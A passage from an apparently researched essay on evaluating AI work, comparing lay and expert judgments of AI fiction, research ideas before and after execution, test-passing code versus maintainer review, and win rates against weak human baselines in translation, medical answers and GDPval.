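Ismayilzada and colleagues' experts were two psychology students with some experience of creative writing, so their study is weak evidence about experts. Lay ratings rose with the number of different words in a story and fell the more the story differed from others written from the same three words. The experts' ratings rose with that difference. The researchers conclude that complicated language creates an illusion of creativity for untrained readers.

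The amount each group read could explain part of the difference. The experts scored all 431 stories, while the average lay rater scored about 14. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the AI stories, and "in the heart of a" appeared another 20 times. A reader may find such a phrase pleasant at first but will tire of it after seeing it dozens of times. Lay raters might have become just as impatient if they had read all the stories.

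### What a name does to a story

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University had 1,682 lay readers rate short stories for quality and engagement, and the AI stories scored higher, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). The research appeared in *Judgment and Decision Making*, and *Bot or not* seems to be an earlier version of it. In the first study in *Bot or not*, 1,498 adults each read one story by a person or by ChatGPT. Half were told that a human had written it and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it. Readers rated the AI-written story higher in quality and more absorbing, but they also gave higher ratings to stories they believed were human. The effect was smaller in a New York Times quiz cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, where 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

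Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, measured how far a label can shift a choice. They used *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write versions of thirty of them. Their 556 participants chose which of two versions better matched the intended style. Participants chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels, and 61.5% with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels on identical texts therefore raised GPT-4's share by 13.7 percentage points, while its share without labels was only about five points above an even split.

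The penalty for an AI label is hard to remove. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants. Researchers varied the writing's form, perspective and emotional tone, and swapped human characters for aliens and robots, but readers still rated work lower when it had an AI label. Justin Berg, a co-author of research on this penalty, says in University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* that his team also tried making the AI seem more human and presenting the story as a collaboration, but "nothing reliably reduced the bias".

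Ratings, however, record only what people say. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, showed 654 people a short story labeled as written by either a human or an AI and measured how much money and work they would give to finish it. Johnson (2025), in *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works*, explains that readers said they preferred the story labeled human but were willing to spend just as much on the one labeled AI. The label apparently did not change how much they wanted to know the ending.

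These label effects matter for the expert studies because a reader who recognises AI prose can infer the label. A comparison that is blind for general readers can therefore be only partly blind for experts. This skill may come more from long exposure to chatbots than from literary training. In the *Judgment and Decision Making* study, people identified the author correctly only about 40% to 52% of the time, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Experience with AI helped them, but familiarity with fiction did not.

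### Whether a reader's taste can be wrong

The general readers in the fiction study preferred the AI passages, and it is hard to say what they got wrong. They judged which passage was better written, and they may have been right about which one they enjoyed.

Errors are easier to detect in judgments of style than in judgments of quality, because the readers had the author's own prose in front of them. Whether a passage sounds like Margaret Atwood depends on Atwood's sentences as well as on the reader's enjoyment. With ordinary prompting, the experts found the human imitation closer 71% of the time and showed fair agreement with one another, while the general readers were split almost evenly. If there was a real difference in likeness, most general readers missed it. This seems to be stronger evidence for expert reading than the disagreement about quality, which gets more attention.

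A lay reader can still be wrong about quality in a limited sense, by liking something he or she would stop liking after getting to know it better. David Hume argued in 1757 that good judges of art owe their authority partly to practice and to having compared many works. By that standard, a first reading of one AI story is weak evidence even about the reader's own taste, since readers can see how AI stories repeat one another only by reading many of them. But the experiments described here did not ask lay readers to judge the same stories again after reading many more like them, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds. Some would surely have kept their preference, and it's hard to see on what grounds an expert could overrule them.

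Whether to rely on general readers or experts depends on what the judgment is for. Chakrabarty and colleagues study whether AI imitations could take sales from authors, so they treat the general readers, who resemble book buyers, as the better guide. A literary magazine choosing what to print would have more use for the experts. One group's preference doesn't show that the other has misjudged in either case.

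### Expertise and time

These studies mostly compare different people, so they provide much less evidence about what happens when the same person looks longer. In the fiction study, both experts and general readers had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, with evidence from the text, and the researchers excluded participants who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. General readers therefore preferred AI prose even when they read with a fair amount of attention. The study can't show what the experts would have chosen at a glance, or what general readers would have chosen after an hour.

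These studies do not cleanly isolate even the effect of expertise. The experts earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour, so the experts may have had more reason to take care. In the short-story study, the experts read about thirty times as many stories. Hosking and colleagues caught errors that the crowd workers had missed, but they presumably both knew more and looked harder. Chiang and colleagues' comparison of graduate students with Arena's voters has the same weakness.

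The claim that a hurried reader would reach the expert's verdict by slowing down is mostly an extrapolation from differences between groups, because direct tests seem to be rare for AI-generated writing. One such test would give the same kind of raters the same outputs and randomly vary only the time allowed. Another would keep the time fixed and vary only whether raters had to look up the claims in the outputs.

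Whether extra time can make up for a lack of expertise probably depends on the kind of fault. Anyone can open a cited page, so extra time should help lay raters find faults that can be checked this way nearly as much as it helps experts. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study knew enough to run the code and mostly needed to do it. More time may change little with fiction, because a reader who values a smooth sentence will probably still value it on the second reading. If so, a company that can't afford experts could get part of the benefit on factual work by paying lay raters to look things up, but the same spending would improve its judgments of prose much less.

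## The case for judging work by using it

Looking things up helps only when someone has already found the answer. Even an expert can't tell from a proposal whether an experiment will work, because nobody has the result yet. People who want AI work judged by use conclude that an expert's assessment of such a proposal is a forecast, and that we should trust it only as much as the expert's forecasting record justifies.

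### Research ideas before and after the experiment

The best evidence for this view comes from Si and colleagues, who paid researchers to carry out ideas that other experts had already scored as written proposals. The ideas came from the team's earlier study, and all proposed new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as factual accuracy, safety and social bias. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the AI-generated ones.

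Forty-three researchers finished the task. Each chose their preferred topics, and the team gave them a random idea from those topics without saying whether a person or an LLM had written it. Twenty-four received AI ideas and 19 received human ones. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. They worked for 103 hours on average, and each submitted code and a four-page paper. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

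| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | Change | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

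The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.88 points on effectiveness and 1.98 overall, while the human ideas' scores fell by 0.05 and 0.63. The drop was significantly larger for the AI ideas on all four measures.

The AI ideas started ahead of the human ideas and finished behind them on every score, but the evidence for this reversal is much weaker than the evidence that their scores fell. If each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, the human ideas finish significantly ahead on everything except novelty. But reviews of the same project aren't independent, since four people who read about the same failed experiment will all mark it down. When each idea counts once, there are only 43 data points and none of the differences is significant, so the AI ideas lost their lead but may not have been worse.

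Comments from people who read only the proposals suggest that they often assumed the method would work when scoring them. One thought an AI idea worth publishing "if the experiments show significant improvements". Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and nearly all of them discussed how well the method had performed. They also raised problems that readers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked, such as a heavy need for computing power or a missing comparison with standard methods. One AI idea, Empathetic Cascading Networks, got a low overall score because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

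The scores given to the written proposals were also poor at predicting which ideas would do well. On most measures, an idea's score before the experiment correlated only weakly with its score afterwards. For excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative, so the proposals that most excited readers tended to get lower excitement scores than the others after the experiment. This could be chance, since there were only 24 AI ideas, but it gives no evidence that expert readers can pick the most promising ones.

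### Other explanations for the fall

Harsher reviewers probably don't explain why the AI ideas scored lower as finished projects than as proposals. Different people reviewed the two stages, but Si and colleagues recruited both groups from a similar population and kept the review forms as close as they could. A harsher second group would also have marked down the human ideas, which kept almost exactly the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The second group is also unlikely to have recognised the AI ideas by their prose, because human researchers wrote the papers for both the AI and the human ideas.

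Reviewers probably expect more of a finished paper than of a proposal, which may be why even the human ideas lost 0.63 points overall. The AI ideas lost 1.98, and a uniformly stricter standard can't explain the extra 1.35. A stricter standard could still have hurt the AI ideas more, because the LLM was worse at planning experiments that people could afford. Six of its proposals called for human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers who carried them out used automatic scoring instead. In one case, the plan to use native speakers had been a main reason for the early excitement, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of manual evaluation. But when Si and colleagues left out all six projects, the AI ideas still fell significantly further than the human ones.

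The researchers assigned AI ideas had published more than the others (a median of 11 papers, against 5) and said they knew their topics slightly better, so they probably weren't less able. They spent less time on their projects, an average of 94 hours against 113, perhaps because they tried less hard or because a weak idea leaves less to work on. Reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups and the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas, so a difference in effort probably doesn't explain much. The effect of dropouts is harder to assess. Of the 66 people who started, 23 didn't finish, nearly all for personal reasons according to Si and colleagues. The comparison would be somewhat unfair if people with dull ideas quit more readily in one group than in the other.

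Regression to the mean can lower average scores when researchers select ideas because they scored well. An idea's score reflects partly its merit and partly luck, such as a generous reviewer, so researchers who select this way will pick many lucky ideas, and the average will fall when those ideas are scored again, even if nothing else has changed. Si and colleagues instead drew ideas at random within each topic, so lucky and unlucky scores should roughly cancel out within each group.

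However, the AI ideas had already been through a selection process. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) describes how the system generated about 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates until about 200 remained, and expanded these into full proposals. The system then compared the proposals in pairs over five rounds to find the strongest. The human ideas did not go through these comparisons. If the LLM and the human reviewers liked the same features of a proposal, the comparisons would have raised the AI ideas' scores as written proposals without making the ideas more likely to work. That would help explain why the early scores were too high.

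If scores on paper were worthless for comparing AI ideas with human ones, both groups would regress to the same average once someone tried them, and the AI ideas' 1.17-point lead on effectiveness would disappear. In the study, the AI ideas went from 1.17 points ahead to 0.66 behind, a gap small enough to be chance. The data therefore fit that assumption quite well, and it is roughly what advocates of judging work by using it believe about scores on paper.

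It is unclear how widely the result applies, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old and ideas about prompting are unusually easy to test. The later verdicts also came from people who spent about 50 minutes reading about the work. Using the ideas produced new evidence, but experts still had to interpret it. The AI ideas lost a full point for novelty, for example, even though carrying out an idea can't make it less new. Reviewers may have recognised older research once they saw the method in detail, and they may also have let disappointing results lower their opinion of everything else.

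### Checking whether an idea is new

Experiments are a poor way to test whether an idea is original, because a copied method works as well as the original. Gupta and Pruthi instead gave 13 researchers 50 AI-written research documents and told them to presume plagiarism and look for the sources. Thirty-six of the documents were new proposals made with Si and colleagues' system, four were examples that team had published, and ten were papers by another system, The AI Scientist.

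The researchers scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers point by point). Gupta and Pruthi counted a 4 or 5 as plagiarism and wrote to the earlier papers' authors to confirm it. The authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. Including six more cases in which the authors could not be reached raises the figure to 36%.

One of the confirmed cases was a proposal that Si and colleagues had published as an example. Its method matched that of a 2023 paper on measuring an LLM's uncertainty, but with terms renamed. For example, a "weighted adjacency matrix" had become a "resonance graph". The expert reviewers in the earlier study hadn't noticed. Gupta and Pruthi think this was because the reviewers were scoring novelty and feasibility and had no reason to look for a source.

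The study had no human proposals for comparison, so we don't know how often a determined search would find a close match for a human researcher's idea. People who presume plagiarism may also see it too readily, and in four cases the earlier papers' authors lowered the score by two points or more. The 24% already reflects those lower scores. In the confirmed cases, Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, found none of the sources, and the academic search system OpenScholar found one.

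The claim that people can judge work only by using it is too strong, because a suspicious reader with access to the literature can find a fault that 100 hours of experiments might never reveal.

### Code that passes its tests

Software is much quicker to try than a research idea, because a computer can run it in minutes. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, relies on this. A model solves a problem if its change to the code passes a set of tests. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, which compares the tests with the judgment of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to the code, and merging it means accepting it into the project.

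Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 of the problems. The changes came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and didn't know who had written each change. For each one, they accepted it or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason. Most of the changes had passed the tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any failing change, and checked this on 31 failing changes for 27 problems. The tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one of those problems.

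Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR took this as the highest rate that good work could expect and adjusted the models' results accordingly:

adjusted acceptance rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

With this adjustment, a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. The models' adjusted scores from the maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores on the automated tests, compared with 35 points lower before the adjustment. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems, while the maintainers would have accepted about 23% of their solutions, for an adjusted score of 33%.

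The adjustment assumes that maintainers turn down good AI changes as often as good human ones. It also depends on just 47 human changes, and METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty from such a small sample. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes. If so, the 68% is too high and the true gap is somewhat smaller than 24 points, but it is unlikely to disappear.

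Some of the rejected changes were false positives that didn't solve the problem or had bugs. Others broke something elsewhere in the project. Many worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, and these complaints made up a growing share of rejections as Anthropic's models improved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus.

In this study, the benchmark tests ran the code, while the maintainers read it without the automatic checks they normally rely on, which METR couldn't provide. The study therefore doesn't show that real use is a better judge than an artificial benchmark. After the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests still didn't satisfy an expert reader. Tests show how a program behaves now in the situations someone thought to test, but a maintainer also has to consider who will need to understand and change the code in two years.

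METR cautions that each model had one attempt and no chance to revise, whereas human programmers usually revise their work when a reviewer requests changes. It expects that better prompting could fix many of the faults. The study also covers only one benchmark and one way of running the models on it. METR found weak signs that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test results, but these mostly disappeared when it looked only at the models that had been the best of their time.

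### Newer models and harder tests

Nobody seems to have repeated METR's study with the models of 2026. The nearest equivalent is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. For *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and listed what they would require before accepting a solution. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and the rest earn points for quality. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

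These numbers aren't comparable with METR's, because they are scores rather than acceptance rates, the tasks are meant to be hard, and Cognition sells coding tools. Automatic tests and an AI judge also applied the maintainers' requirements, so the maintainers didn't read the solutions themselves. The results do suggest that models still had trouble meeting maintainers' standards in mid-2026. In later versions, a model scores zero if it consults an online source that contains the solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

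One of Cognition's examples shows a fault that running the program wouldn't reveal. The task was to send every warning message through a single new function. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others the old way. The user sees the same message either way, but if a programmer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there.

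Once an expert has thought of such a problem, someone can often write a test for it. *SWE-Gate* (2026) builds separate tests from requirements that maintainers had raised when reviewing real changes, such as compatibility with existing code. Many AI repairs that fixed the original problem failed these extra tests. Running the code exposed the faults, but only after careful readers had worked out what to test.

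### What happens after the code goes in

If half of the test-passing AI code is unfit to merge, companies that merge a lot of it should run into trouble. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, and about 90% of all pull requests had the company's label for AI-written work.

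The share of pull requests that were reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly over this period. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of METR's result, because developers would have had to remove code that obviously failed in daily use.

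The measure is indirect, though, because he and his colleagues counted how many changes were themselves reverts and didn't trace whether particular AI-written changes later had to be removed. Each developer's reverts increased by about 1.4 times on the study's estimates, but all changes increased by about 1.8 times, so reverts fell as a share of all changes. Programmers may also patch bad code, work around it or put up with it, and none of these counts as a revert.

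Someone also has to notice a fault before the change is reverted, and people at this company were looking less closely. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If a team makes 1,000 changes, 40 of them faulty, and notices and reverts half of the faulty ones, its revert rate is 2%. If a year later it makes 2,000 changes, 160 of them faulty, but catches only a quarter of those, it reverts 40 and the rate is still 2%, although the share of faulty changes has doubled. There is no evidence that this happened at the company, and the new AI reviewers may have caught many of the faults. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and say their measures miss outages and code that is hard to maintain.

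Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) finds that people reverted Claude Code's changes 32% less often than human changes in the same projects. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) finds no sign of a broad decline in code quality after projects adopted AI. But *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), which used an automatic code checker, finds an increase in less visible problems. In projects with no earlier sign of AI tools, coding agents led to about 18% more warnings and 35% more complexity. People have no reason to revert a complicated function that works, but it takes longer to change. METR's maintainers complained about something close to this, so their objections may be valid even though revert rates are low.

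Even a merge is weak evidence that anyone has examined the code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-written pull requests on GitHub got no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing for the rest. A merge is a deep verdict when a maintainer has read the change before accepting it, but not when a program approved it or someone merged it unread.

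### From code to releases and users

Releases are a further step towards use. A release is a numbered version of a program that its developers have judged ready and packaged for other people. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who took up AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The full set of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases by only 30%.

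On these figures, developers made about twice as many commits per release as before. Some of the extra code may have been poor and never reached users. But a release can contain any number of changes, and a team on a monthly schedule will make twelve releases a year however much code it writes. Demirer and colleagues consider the main bottleneck to be the time people take to review, test and plan.

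Their results for autocomplete, the oldest of the tools, support them. It raised commits by 36% but releases by only 10%. Programmers saw every suggestion before accepting it, so unread AI code can hardly have caused the gap. The slower growth in releases therefore shows that coding activity is a bad measure of finished software, but it doesn't show that the AI-written code was bad.

App store data come closer to measuring use, because strangers decide whether to install a program. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. As a stand-in for use, Demirer and colleagues counted the ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months. Total ratings stayed roughly level between 2024 and 2025. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Total downloads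 of new Android apps and Chrome extensions did not increase.

Many of the new apps may not be worth using, or many may be good but undiscovered, since people have limited attention and stores can promote only so many apps. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which, and their data leave out software that companies write for internal use. Download figures depend on an app's publicity as well as its quality, so they can't settle the question alone. Paying people to use a random sample of new apps for a few weeks would be a better test, because it would include apps that nobody had found.

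## What a comparison with a flawed baseline shows

Finding out whether people use a piece of work can take months, so many evaluations instead compare the AI's work with a person's work on the same task and report a win rate. Even if a win rate of 50% means that the AI does the job as well as a professional, this is reassuring only if the professional's work was good. If half of the professional's work was unusable, an AI that wins half the time may also be producing unusable work half the time.

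### Why a win rate doesn't measure adequacy

Suppose every piece of work is either acceptable or not. The AI's output is acceptable with probability a, and the baseline with probability b. When only one of the two is acceptable, judges always choose it. Otherwise, they choose either with equal probability.

Call the chance that only the AI's output is acceptable P₁ and the chance that only the baseline is acceptable P₂. The AI wins every case of the first kind and half of the cases where the judges toss a coin:

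win rate = P₁ + (1 − P₁ − P₂)/2 = 0.5 + (P₁ − P₂)/2

P₁ equals a minus the chance that both are acceptable, and P₂ equals b minus the same chance. The difference between them is therefore a − b, which gives

win rate = 0.5 + (a − b)/2

This holds even if the person and the AI tend to fail on the same difficult tasks. The table compares an AI whose work is acceptable half the time with three baselines. The last column assumes that judges call a tie instead of choosing at random, and that the AI and the person fail independently.

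| Baseline work that is acceptable | AI win rate | AI wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 95% | 27.5% | 52.5% |

An AI's win rate against a baseline doesn't show how often the AI's work is acceptable unless we also know how often the baseline's work is. If a is the share of the AI's work that is acceptable and b is the share of the baseline's, then a = b + 2 × (win rate) − 1. A 50% win rate is consistent with an AI and a person who both succeed 95% of the time, or who both succeed 5% of the time.

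A poor baseline does less harm when the aim is to rank AI systems. If two systems face the same baseline, b cancels out, and the gap between their win rates is half the gap between their acceptance rates. The baseline matters more when someone uses a win rate to claim that AI has caught up with people or that its work is ready to use.

### The dispute over human parity in translation

Machine translation researchers had this argument before today's chatbots existed. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system had matched professional translators. Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence at a time and scored how well the English conveyed the Chinese. The researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for machine and human translations.

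By that definition, the system tied with the professionals, and it scored significantly higher than a set of crowdsourced translations by non-professionals. The same machine output therefore matched or beat the human translations depending on who had written them.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk reused Microsoft's machine and professional translations but changed the judges and the amount of text they saw. Professional translators compared the two versions as single sentences or as whole articles. With single sentences, they preferred the machine's version for accuracy of meaning 50% of the time and the human one 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. With whole articles, they preferred the human version 52% to 37%, a significant difference. Some faults, such as translating a name differently in two paragraphs, can't be seen in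 a single sentence.

Professional judges overturned the parity claim on accuracy only when they saw whole articles rather than single sentences. On fluency, however, they preferred the human version in both conditions, by 51% to 32% for sentences and 50% to 22% for articles.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues examined the test's source texts. About half of the "Chinese" sentences had been translated from English, and the system was translating them back. Translated prose tends to be simpler than original prose, which probably made the machine's job easier. When the researchers used only sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were judged better than the machine's. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and were better at telling human from machine work. The researchers also found important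 mistakes in the human translations, so some of the machine's success had come from being compared with faulty work.

Several of these critics then wrote *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* together (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They counted errors instead of asking only for preferences, and found significantly fewer in the professional translations than in Microsoft's output. They concluded that the finding of parity resulted from weaknesses in the evaluation, although its design followed the field's best practice at the time.

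Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) did this on a larger scale in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, using the leading systems from a 2020 translation competition. Professional translators read whole documents and marked each error by type and severity. A minor error usually added 1 penalty point, a major one 5, and a sentence too garbled to count as a translation 25. Crowd workers at the competition had ranked some machine systems level with or above human translators, but the professionals ranked every human translation above every system. From English into German, the best human translation had fewer than one penalty point per passage, and the best system had about two.

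These systems are now very old, so the studies are weak evidence about machine translation in 2026. They remain useful because several teams changed the verdict without changing the translations. Freitag and colleagues' scoring also records how much better one translation is than another, whereas a preference looks the same whether the difference is a comma or getting the meaning right.

### News summaries and medical advice

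For years, researchers tested automatic summaries against reference texts written for other purposes. One standard collection used the bullet points that CNN and the Daily Mail printed with their articles. Another, XSum, used the opening sentence of each BBC article as the "summary" of the rest. That sentence often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article, so a reader who has only the remaining text would think they were made up.

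*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) had people rate these references alongside summaries from LLMs. The references did badly, and judges found that fewer than half of the XSum ones were faithful to the article. The best LLM beat them easily. The researchers then paid freelance writers to summarise some of the same articles, and judges rated the writers' summaries about level with the LLM's. The LLM's clear win had depended on a weak human baseline. Matching competent writers was still impressive for a model of that time, and it is a more believable result.

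Medicine has a better-known case. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions Posted to a Public Social Media Forum* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 questions with physicians' answers on a Reddit forum where verified physicians respond to the public for free. Health professionals judged each pair without knowing which answer was which, and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations.

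The physicians were volunteers typing on Reddit, and their replies averaged 52 words against ChatGPT's 211. They had no access to the questioners' medical records and no duty to be thorough. When the researchers looked only at physicians' replies of above-average length, ChatGPT's share fell to about 71%, and to about 62% for the longest quarter of replies. The longer replies may have answered different kinds of questions, but the drop is consistent with much of ChatGPT's lead coming from the physicians' brevity.

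Ayers and colleagues also collected absolute ratings, which many later studies have not. Judges rated 27% of the physicians' replies less than acceptable, against about 3% of ChatGPT's. If these ratings are right, the simple model predicts a win rate for ChatGPT of 0.5 + (0.97 − 0.73)/2, or 62%. The actual figure was about 17 points higher, so the judges must often have chosen between two answers they considered acceptable. They rated ChatGPT's replies far more empathetic, which probably explains some of those choices.

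The study supports the fairly narrow claim that professionals liked ChatGPT's answers better than free replies on a Reddit forum. That might be useful to people who ask medical questions there. The study doesn't show that ChatGPT gave better advice than a doctor gives a patient in a clinic, and the professionals were not checking ChatGPT's answers for invented facts.

### GDPval

OpenAI used a much stronger human baseline in GDPval, its benchmark of professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience in 44 occupations, from nursing to property sales, and accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. These professionals turned real work into tasks, each with a request, any reference files and a finished deliverable. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published results use 220 of them, which take a professional about seven hours each on average.

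In one task, shown on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a technician must draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band. The plan must show where each musician stands, which microphones and loudspeakers they use, and which sounds go to which loudspeaker. It must also be clear enough to send to every venue.

Other experts in the same occupation then ranked unlabelled deliverables. Each AI model did each task three times, and three experts compared each result with the human version, for 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, which makes this some of the most careful judging in any large AI evaluation. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's outputs had many em dashes and xAI's sometimes identified the model as Grok.

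Two experts judging the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, on a measure that gives half credit when one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Random choices would score about 50%, so the experts agreed more than chance would predict, but they still often disagreed. Agreement was higher for weak models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. A single expert's preference therefore probably becomes less informative as the AI's work improves.

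The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Many readers concluded from this result that AI had nearly caught up with professionals.

### The same AI work against experts with AI

A later experiment used the same tasks and changed only the human work used for comparison. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared the open model GLM 5.2 with experts working alone and with experts who used AI. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the AI-assisted deliverables about half as often as it did the unassisted ones. The experts who used AI also finished about 23% sooner.

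The verdict on the same AI output again changed a lot when the baseline changed, most likely because experts did better work with AI help. But the judge was an AI model, which may have rated AI-assisted documents higher just for their style. Its verdicts matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, which is too few to rule that out.

Zeinali and colleagues also convert results into money. They credit the AI's deliverable with the full wage cost of the expert's time if it wins or ties, and with nothing if it loses. They call this rule conservative because a losing deliverable may still have some use. But the rule is generous whenever the AI ties with poor human work, since even a useless spreadsheet is credited with the full amount if the expert's is equally useless.

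### File format and layout

The AI models won more often with formatted files than with plain text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons when the deliverable was plain text, but 45% for Excel files, 46% for PDFs and 48% for PowerPoint. GPT-5 won 22% for plain text and 36% for Excel. The Decoder suspects that neat layout impressed the judges even when the content was no better.

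This is plausible, but Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the occupations and tasks that call for plain text tend to differ from those that call for slides or spreadsheets. An editor may be harder to beat at writing than a sales manager is at making a spreadsheet.

Comparing the two leading models is more informative because both did the same tasks. GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly, while Claude Opus 4.1 was stronger on document formatting and slide layout. Claude came first overall, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. For example, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. The researchers then wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to convert its files to images, look for visual faults and make some checks on content. The squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

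Some of this is reasonable professional judgment. Professionals don't want to send a client a report full of black squares, and a stage plan that is hard to read fails at its main purpose. But a tidy plan can also fail, for example by sending the wrong sound to the drummer's loudspeaker, and that fault is much easier to miss. A win rate doesn't measure how often experts chose the tidy version with the hidden mistake.

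### How badly the losing work failed

Patwardhan and colleagues went beyond preferences by asking another group of experts how bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, like a false diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's. The remaining 48% or so were for work judged usable but weaker than the human's.

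GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. On these ratings, at most 18% of everything it produced both lost and was unfit for use. If all its winning deliverables were usable, at least 82% of its work was usable, more than twice its win rate. The comparison with strong professionals made GPT-5 look much worse than an absolute standard would have.

But nobody rated the winning deliverables this way. Some may have won only because the human version was worse, and an expert who preferred a good-looking report may have missed a wrong total in it. The human deliverables didn't get severity ratings either, so there is no way to tell whether GPT-5's rate of catastrophic failures was unusual.

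Catastrophic failures also have almost no effect on the win rate. They made up at most 2% of GPT-5's deliverables, so turning all of them into wins would have raised its score by less than 2 points, while the prompt about formatting raised it by 5. But if a company used the work unchecked and each such failure cost it $20,000, a 2% failure rate would lead to an average loss of $400 per task, more than the $361 that the researchers estimate for the professional's time. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates of savings leave out catastrophic mistakes.

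### Whether a professional is the right baseline

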